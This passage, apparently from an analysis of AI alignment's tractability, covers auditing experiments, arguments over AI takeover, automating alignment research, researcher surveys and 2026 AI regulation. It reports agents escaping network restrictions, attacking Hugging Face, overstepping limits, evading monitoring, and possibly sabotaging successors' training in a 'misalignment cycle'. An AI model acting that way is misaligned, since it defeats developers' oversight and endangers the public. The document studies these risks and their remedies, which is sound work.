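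Skilled human work helped where someone could point to a specific weakness. On AuditBench, text completion alone did no better than ordinary conversation, but it became the best tool after researchers added a helper model to supply varied openings. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI also had teams of agents attack its test environments, which exposed more flaws for it to fix before it resumed training on 1 October.

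Extra effort has helped least on the hardest auditing targets, where a dozen tools made almost no difference. A better idea could change that, but nobody yet knows how many researchers it would take to find one. These experiments also measure only changes in scores. Nobody knows how much a higher score reduces the chance of catastrophe, particularly in systems stronger than those tested, so the results don't give a value for tractability in the strict sense.

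Once a failure has several good benchmarks, agents can test hundreds of remedies for a few hundred dollars in model fees. They can't help with a failure that has no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues warn that some failures are too new, or were too minor in weaker models, for anyone to have built one. Someone has to notice those failures, reproduce them reliably and design a test that the model won't recognise as a test. On the evidence so far, an experienced researcher would add more by doing that than by proposing another training method for sycophancy.

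## Whether progress will carry over to more capable systems

The 2026 experiments show that developers can change how current models behave. This is evidence of tractability only if the same methods, or later versions of them, work on systems that may be hiding their aims and whose output people cannot check. 80,000 Hours thinks more work would reduce the risk, but warns that RLHF and similar methods might stop working once models are too advanced for people to evaluate their outputs directly. Some researchers expect to deal with this in stages, learning from each generation of models. Others think results from weak models are almost no evidence about strong ones.

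### The pessimistic argument and the replies to it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known pessimistic case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded MIRI and Soares is its president. Their argument depends on the premises that training does not set a system's goals precisely, that tests run before a system is dangerous do not represent what comes later, and that nobody can correct the first serious failure.

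Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about goals with a comparison to natural selection. Selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave people a liking for sweet food because sugar supplied calories. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no calories, so the liking no longer reliably leads them to calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. A system may come to want things that only accompanied reward during training, and pursuing those things may lead it away from what its developers intended once it has more options. Developers understand the training procedure, but they can't work out a system's goals from the billions of numbers that training produces.

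In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the comparison with natural selection. Natural selection had no direct access to brains, whereas developers can read every number in a network, and training changes each one in the direction that improves performance. Developers can also test a model in any situation, reset it and repeat the test thousands of times. Belrose and Pope prefer a comparison with the brain's innate reward system. Its signals are simple and easy to fool, yet nearly everyone develops parental instincts and some empathy for friends. They add that models learn human moral judgements easily, because text is full of them, and will probably do so before they are capable of elaborate deception.

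This reply weakens the comparison with evolution, but parts of it need more support. A model can know what people value without acting on it, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals can earn the same reward in training as one that does share them. Belrose and Pope answer that training would reuse the circuitry behind the pretence for something more productive. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the effect would be in a very capable system.

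Yudkowsky and Soares seem right that present training leaves goals imprecise. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, overstepped limits that OpenAI wanted it to respect. But their conclusion also requires the error to be large enough that a powerful system acting on it would push humanity aside, and their sucralose example doesn't show that. People's values differ in many ways, and most of the differences aren't dangerous.

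The premise about tests depends on timing, because developers can only test their methods before an AI system could overpower humanity, but the methods have to work afterward. Before that point, a system would gain nothing by starting a conflict it could not win, so it has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to the engineers of a space probe, who can test it on the ground for as long as they like but cannot reach it if something breaks in flight.

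Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt such a sudden change will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. They expect people to want a system to work reliably on less important decisions before giving it important ones, and a system that misunderstood its instructions in dangerous ways would fail on those first. They also think control need not depend on a system's goals, because companies can restrict its permissions, audit it, monitor it and build in fail-safes.

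80,000 Hours doubts that people will keep this control for long. It points out that AI systems working alone have already outperformed human-AI teams in chess and medical diagnosis. If involving a person makes the results worse, companies will have a strong reason to remove the person.

AI companies' use of their own systems is an early test of whether trust in AI will grow with demonstrated reliability. So far, companies are handing over work before anyone can reliably tell which systems can be trusted with it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit Apollo Research, describes how the companies are delegating AI research to AI agents. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, or at most one in a million of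 all records. According to the report, standard alignment tests also recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

This counts against the prediction that people will be cautious, but it doesn't show that caution would fail. The controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are available, and a company that restricted its agents' permissions more tightly might avoid most of the incidents seen so far.

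Few people dispute that if a system permanently overpowers humanity, nobody can fix the method and try again. Paul Christiano accepted this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), but he argued that researchers can still learn beforehand by studying deception and other failures in weaker systems, finding out which remedies work, and applying the lessons to stronger ones.

The incidents of 2026 give his view some support. Pistillo and colleagues classify them as "bounded" loss of control, meaning that people could still contain the damage, though events of this kind might do a great deal of harm. The incidents led OpenAI to find flaws and repair some of them. However, lessons from a system that breaks rules openly to finish a task may not apply to one that waits to break them until it can succeed.

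Gradual correction also takes time. In September 2026, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). One can believe both that researchers can learn from weaker systems and that they may run out of time to do it.

The argument works only if all three premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones are true, should give the whole argument a 51% chance of being right. That is an enormous risk, but it also leaves a nearly even chance that work on present models is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident in the argument, and they conclude that the world should halt development.

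### How hard alignment turns out to be

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* offers a way to organise this disagreement, describing three kinds of scenario based on how difficult alignment proves to be.

In the easy case, existing methods are already largely sufficient. These include RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers to follow written rules and then trains on the revisions. Advanced AI could still do harm through misuse or economic disruption, but a takeover would be very unlikely. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, and preventing it takes a large scientific and engineering effort, which could succeed. In the near-impossible case, people cannot control a system much more capable than they are, so the only safe choice is not to build one.

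Belrose and Pope are close to the easy end. Yudkowsky and Soares are effectively at the hard end, because they think alignment is possible in principle but far beyond present knowledge. The title of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is a stronger claim than theirs.

Extra work matters most in the intermediate case. If alignment is easy, the existing field and the companies will probably solve it anyway. If it is nearly impossible, twice as many researchers will probably fail too. An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be:

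| | Easy | Intermediate | Near-impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe with the present field | 1% | 50% | 95% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the field doubles | 0.5% | 35% | 94% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | 0.5 | 15 | 1 |

Nobody knows which case is the real one, so the value of doubling the field is an average of these reductions, weighted by the probability of each case. For someone who gives the three cases 30%, 40% and 30%, the reduction is

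0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.45 percentage points.

The intermediate case accounts for 6 of the 6.45 points. The next table compares this undecided person with an optimist and a pessimist who accept the same invented effects but give the cases different probabilities.

| | Easy / intermediate / near-impossible | Risk now | Reduction from doubling the field | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
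| Undecided | 30% / 40% / 30% | 48.8% | 6.5 points | 13% |
| Optimist | 90% / 9% / 1% | 6.4% | 1.8 points | 29% |
| Pessimist | 5% / 10% / 85% | 85.8% | 2.4 points | 3% |

The last column shows tractability as 80,000 Hours measures it. The optimist's figure is about ten times the pessimist's, but they put almost the same value on the extra work because the optimist thinks there is much less risk to remove. Two people can therefore disagree about whether alignment is tractable and still roughly agree on how much good another researcher would do. In this example, someone who is unsure which of them is right has the most reason to join the field.

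The results depend heavily on the 15-point reduction, and no experiment has measured a comparable effect. Another pessimist might also believe that doubling the field does nothing in the near-impossible case, which would reduce the 2.4 points to 1.5.

Success on present models should change someone's probabilities only if it is more likely in some cases than in others. Suppose the undecided person learns that a training method works on today's models, and thinks this had a 90% chance if alignment is easy, 80% in the intermediate case and 70% if alignment is nearly impossible. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities for the three cases move only slightly, from 30/40/30 to about 34/40/26. If the three chances were 90%, 50% and 10%, the same success would move them to 54/40/6.

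Much of the dispute is over which of these sets of numbers is more realistic. If tests on weak systems do not show how strong ones will behave, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, good results are nearly as likely when the problem is hopeless as when it is easy. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in its 2023 essay, saying that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Belrose and Pope think current results are much more informative than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

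The incidents of 2026 would be surprising if existing methods were already sufficient, so they are fairly strong evidence against the easy case. They are much weaker evidence on whether the problem is of intermediate difficulty or nearly impossible, since developers would have trouble with capable agents in both cases. To tell those two cases apart, researchers would need to know whether their methods work against a system that understands the test and has something to hide. So far, the methods have mostly failed on the hardest auditing targets.

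### Letting AI systems do the research

If people cannot solve alignment fast enough, AI systems might do it for them. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a very large scale. Developers would first align a system well enough to trust it with research, then use many copies of it to work out how to align a more capable system, and repeat the process with that system.

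AI agents could greatly increase the labour available for safety research. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If 2% of them, or about 600, worked on safety, they would match the technical staff of the whole safety field as counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

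If the 1,100 people in the safety field used agents as heavily as OpenAI does, and an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, they would do about 7,400 person-years of work in a year. The field has done perhaps 5,800 in its entire history. On the logarithmic model, with each doubling of past work solving 10% of the problem, one such year would solve about 12% of it, compared with 2.5% in an ordinary year. The true figure would be lower because an agent's day is often worth less than a skilled researcher's, but even a fraction of this increase would expand the field faster than hiring ever has.

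This affects which work is worth doing now. If agents could write a paper in 2028, writing it in 2026 only makes it available two years earlier. That can still matter a lot if dangerous systems arrive in those two years. Research into how far people can trust the agents is more valuable, because developers need the answer before they can safely rely on the rest of the plan.

The main difficulty is whether the agents can be trusted. Pistillo and colleagues describe how misaligned agents inside a company could slow down research on misalignment, corrupt the data or reward models used to train a successor, or distort the evaluations that would reveal the successor's faults. The successor would then be more capable but still misaligned, and could do the same to the next system. The researchers call this a "misalignment cycle". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that even honest agents could make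 errors that nobody notices.

Small chances of failure add up over several generations. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the intended goals and nobody could repair a failure, the goals would survive ten generations only about 60% of the time. People might improve these odds by repairing some failures, but only if they noticed them.

One proposal is to have trusted weaker systems supervise stronger ones, which then supervise still stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this would succeed in four games. It uses Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate is about 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three.

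Developers don't have to trust an agent completely to use its work. If an agent proposes a training method, they can test it on problems the agent has never seen, so an agent with bad intentions would have to produce a method that passes. They could also give the same task to different models and compare the answers. These precautions help much less with deciding what the tests should measure.

People are also under pressure to check less. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has said that sessions with its model Claude consist of around 80% waiting for human input. They explain the pressure with Amdahl's law, a result from computing about processes in which only some stages get faster. If a share *f* of the work runs *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

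overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose AI agents work 20 times faster than human researchers. If agents can take over 90% of capabilities research, that research speeds up by a factor of 6.9. If they can take over only 60% of alignment research, because the rest needs human judgement, alignment research speeds up by a factor of 2.3, a third as much. Alignment researchers could keep up by letting agents make the remaining judgements too, but those are the ones people are least able to check.

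These percentages are invented, and the comparison could come out differently. Capabilities research depends on large training runs, which agents can't finish sooner by having ideas faster, while many alignment experiments run on small models in under an hour. A company could also assign a larger share of its agents than of its staff to alignment. But the agents' abilities don't favour safety by themselves, so a plan to automate alignment research needs some way to keep capabilities research from getting most of the benefit.

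*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Seventeen researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding or research for internal use, which would make it harder for outsiders to see how much of the labour went to safety.

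### What researchers say in surveys

80,000 Hours cites AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) on both neglect and tractability. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses, and gave each respondent only some of the questions.

Respondents to the questions about alignment first read a passage in which Stuart Russell summarises the power-seeking argument. AI Impacts then asked, "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" and how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. It separately asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it currently does.

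| Question | More or much more | About the same | Less or much less | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the alignment problem | 57% | 30% | 13% | 1,274 |
| Value of working on it today | 31% | 39% | 30% | 1,321 |
| Priority for AI safety research | 70% | 22% | 8% | 1,329 |

The 57% figure is weaker evidence against tractability than it first appears, because a problem can be harder than most others in AI and still be solvable with twice as much effort. The question about value is more relevant to someone choosing a career, and respondents were almost evenly split on it. That result is less encouraging than the much more often quoted finding that 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

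The two results are compatible because AI Impacts used a very broad definition of safety research. Its examples included measuring bias in AI models and studying policies to increase the public benefits of AI. A researcher could want much more of this research without seeing special value in working on power-seeking.

AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Respondents answered in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026 and most of the experiments on current models. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. This is not clearly a change from the earlier 70%, which has a sampling error of about two and a half points either way. Portfolio reports no new result on the difficulty of alignment, so the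 57% from 2023 is still the figure to use, with its date.

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power rose from 5% to 10%. But 46% said that powerful AI with badly set goals was a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. This is another reason not to treat support for safety research in general as support for work on power-seeking.

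Only 10% of the people contacted for the later survey responded, and they might have been unusually concerned about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to reply. Portfolio also reports that the later survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find participants. These researchers know the newest systems best, though they also have a financial interest in them.

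Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, that funding from effective altruist organisations may have influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions about existential risk. A different survey avoided suggesting an answer by asking researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, although a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. That survey's response rate was 4%, as Grace points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Its result doesn't conflict with AI Impacts' result, since someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still mention jobs or misinformation first.

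Alignment researchers are a better source on whether their methods will be ready in time, though they chose the field because they were worried. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a survey in which roughly two thirds of them seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Many presumably doubted that alignment research could keep up with AI development at its present pace.

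For the more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists in AI risk judged 24 kinds of risk, first assuming current trends continue and then assuming reasonable, cost-effective mitigation. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the specialists thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without further action, but only five did with mitigation. They evidently think many AI risks are tractable.

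That result is much less informative about power-seeking. The study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so an event could qualify without threatening humanity's control over its future. The number of risks above 10% also doesn't measure how far each risk fell. A drop from 11% to 9% would count the same as a drop from 60% to 1%.

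## Whether policy work can reduce the risk

Rules could reduce the risk from power-seeking AI even if nobody solves alignment. A government could make developers restrict what their systems are allowed to do, admit outside inspectors, or stop building systems above some level of capability. 80,000 Hours lists "policy approaches" alongside research directions that could make the difference, so its claim that the problem is tractable rests partly on policy.

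Policy work matters most to people who think alignment can't be solved in time. Some of them, like Yudkowsky and Soares, believe only a halt would work. In the invented example about the difficulty of alignment, doubling the technical field lowered the risk from 95% to 94% in the case where alignment is nearly impossible. Policy work that made a lasting worldwide halt two percentage points more likely would lower the risk in that case by about 1.9 points, nearly twice as much. Whether any realistic amount of policy work could make a halt that much more likely is a political question.

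### From a bill to a lower risk

A policy reduces the risk only if a government adopts it, it binds the companies, someone enforces it, it addresses the right danger, and developers can't escape it by moving elsewhere. If each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the policy works about 33% of the time. If one condition has only a 10% chance and the others stay at 80%, the total falls to about 4%. Extra policy work then does the most good on the condition least likely to be met, because raising its chance from 10% to 20% would double the total, while raising one of the others from 80% to 90% would increase it by only an eighth.

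Several measures passed the first stage in 2025 and 2026. The last column of the table gives our judgement of where each is most likely to fail.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Checking what companies report |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mostly requires disclosure |
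| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Small fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Companies write the standards they must meet |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; first deadlines on 31 December | Voluntary |

None of these measures limits how capable a model may become.

The European Union has the strongest powers. The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their agents' escapes.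 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January, but the Commission has confirmed only the requests.

The Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). In an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. The Commission has at least asked about reports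 that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a development that matters for power-seeking.

Another dispute is whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers say it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, an AI system that sabotaged safety research inside its developer's computers might fall outside the rules until it escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around this by treating an escape as a failure of the company's risk assessment.

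### The American state laws

New York's law is clearer about systems in internal use. Starting in January, large developers must send the state a summary every three months of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law therefore addresses power-seeking, but only when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

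The same threshold problem affects incident reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and the definition includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar attack would have to meet another part of the definition to be reportable. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, which makes it harder for outside researchers to learn from them.

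New York's RAISE Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, about half of Benaich's combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic, takes in $3 million in about half an hour. The EU's penalty of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $1.5 billion. New York may still get some compliance through publicity and the threat of investigation, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

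Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which no other state does. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the requirements for audits, safety frameworks and incident reports start on 1 January 2028, and only disclosure statements and a ban on false statements start in 2027. The Paypers and Infobae report that the law as a whole takes effect at the start of 2027. The auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

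TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" decisions (WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). The objection is partly right, because standard alignment tests can miss even deliberately misaligned models, and legally requiring audits doesn't improve the tests. But this is more a reason to develop better tests before 2028 than to have no auditors.

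California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. It was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Because the law mostly requires disclosure, it was unlikely to prevent such an attack, though it could help regulators respond to one.

Developers can't easily avoid these laws by relocating. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News. A developer could more easily avoid the laws by selling nothing in those states or by keeping its training below 10²⁶ operations. If companies learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, the threshold will miss models it was meant to cover.

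### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies signed the AI Responsibility Accord, a one-page agreement that sets out four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

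The accord is legally weak, but it is still relevant to power-seeking because one of its aims is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those deadlines will be an early test of whether the companies keep their word. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI companies for deceptive practices, and it might have a case against a company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them.

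A separate government task force may recommend something stronger. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether the law should require companies to report hacking incidents and attempts by AI systems to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Its report is due around February 2027.

### What the companies did voluntarily

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the best-known voluntary commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

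That title soon looked premature. In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said that month that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after another agent got round its network restrictions, and resumed training on 1 October.

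The pauses show that companies will accept delay and expense without a legal order. But each pause followed an incident, covered only part of the company's work and ended when the company itself was satisfied. The pledge Anthropic dropped was a harder commitment to stop before any harm, for as long as safeguards were missing, while rivals carried on. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a company would do this. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused.

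Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Company employees published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Outside evaluators don't slow a company much. Coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries could, but no company can bring about either alone.

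A simple model shows why. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause. If both pause, each gains *s* from the lower risk. A company that pauses alone loses *l* as its rival gets ahead, one that continues alone gains *g*, and if both continue neither gains anything. A company that thinks its rival will pause with probability *p* does better by pausing if

p × s − (1 − p) × l > p × g.

With *s* at 10, *g* at 4 and *l* at 6, the company should pause if *p* is above 50%. Evaluators would be useful if they could confirm that the rival had stopped, because that would raise *p*. If the company cares less about the risk and *s* is only 3, it should continue even if it is certain that the rival will pause. A legal penalty for continuing could still change its decision, and any penalty above 1 would be enough if the company were certain that the rival would obey the law.

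By this reasoning, the executives' statements could be sincere and still lead to nothing. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September, as one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but not alone, or from one that hopes to shape a law it thinks is coming.

### The case that policy is intractable

The strongest argument against policy work is that the same problem exists between countries, where no government can penalize the others. A country that limits its own developers may only hand the lead to a rival. Companies have money and access to politicians, and will use them against any rule that costs them much. Even if countries agreed sincerely, compliance would be hard to verify, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile.

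State efforts to regulate AI have met federal opposition. In 2026 a Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a narrower, weaker one before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In late September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

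Lobbying and evasion can both weaken controls on chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole the Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026. If governments struggle to track physical chips, they would probably find it even harder to check what a company does with them.

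But industry lobbying doesn't always succeed. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after a technology trade group asked for a veto (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Illinois kept the audits despite TechNet's objections, and the Utah bill's Republican sponsor later beat a sitting senator with 69.5% of the primary vote.

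The industry is also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which passed by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (CBS News' *Pritzker to sign Illinois bill aimed at artificial intelligence accountability*). Their support made the bill easier to pass, but it may also mean that the law requires little that the two companies didn't already plan to do. A law that stopped a profitable release would be a much better test of what policy can achieve, and no American state has tried one yet.

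A federal law could strengthen these rules or replace them. The industry's main argument for a single national standard is that differing state rules are costly, especially for small companies. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association made this argument at a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). It is weaker against laws that put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The original FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author is now rewriting it so that states can keep stronger laws, and she wants new audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

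Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Many may have been thinking of data centres rather than of losing control of AI. The new majorities, 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, also fall short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

Verification remains the most serious difficulty. One reply is that the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Nvidia has started to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Tracking chips would help enforce a limit on computing, but would help much less with a rule about how a model reasons or what goals it has. International agreement is also at an early stage. According to Axios, the United States and China agreed in September to open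 a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't limit AI development.

Reliable figures for the two sides' spending don't seem to exist. American lobbying reports give each organisation's total and the subjects it lobbied on, but not how much went to each, so spending on AI can't be separated from spending on copyright or competition law. On the other side, McAleese's figure of 500 non-technical staff includes academics and civil servants as well as campaigners. A ratio based on these numbers would be even less reliable than the comparisons with capital expenditure.

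### Whether small groups have changed outcomes

In one fairly well documented case, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when a user made the same request directly. After the disclosure, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

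Gemini's measured compliance fell after FAR.AI, a small group, disclosed the problem, but that doesn't establish how much of the drop FAR.AI caused. Founders Pledge has a reason to credit the team because it gave them $500,000. Google was also the only major laboratory that already tracked manipulation in its safety framework, so it might have fixed the problem anyway. A comparison with other companies' models would help. If their compliance on the same topics had fallen by 20 points over the same months without any disclosure, the disclosure would explain only about 30 points of Gemini's 50-point drop. The case also involves misuse, so it is better evidence about AI safety broadly than about power-seeking.

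Credit for laws is even harder to assign. The Illinois House voted 110 to 0, so no single group's support decided the result, though someone who got the audit requirement into the text may have mattered a great deal. The incidents of 2026 probably did more than any campaign to put loss of control on the political agenda. Founders Pledge itself argues that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond "whatever the politics", and that the open question is whether they respond adequately. If so, improving a government's response is worth more than persuading it to act, which only brings the response forward by a few months or years.

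Much of that improvement depends on staff who can test models. Founders Pledge says the EU AI Office and the American and British institutes rely on outside expertise to carry out their basic mandates. It gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a team running manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, and $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, whose format for recording test results the American institute has adopted. Both grants are small compared with the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects safety funders to give in 2026. They support enforcement, where regulators now have legal powers but too few people able to use them.
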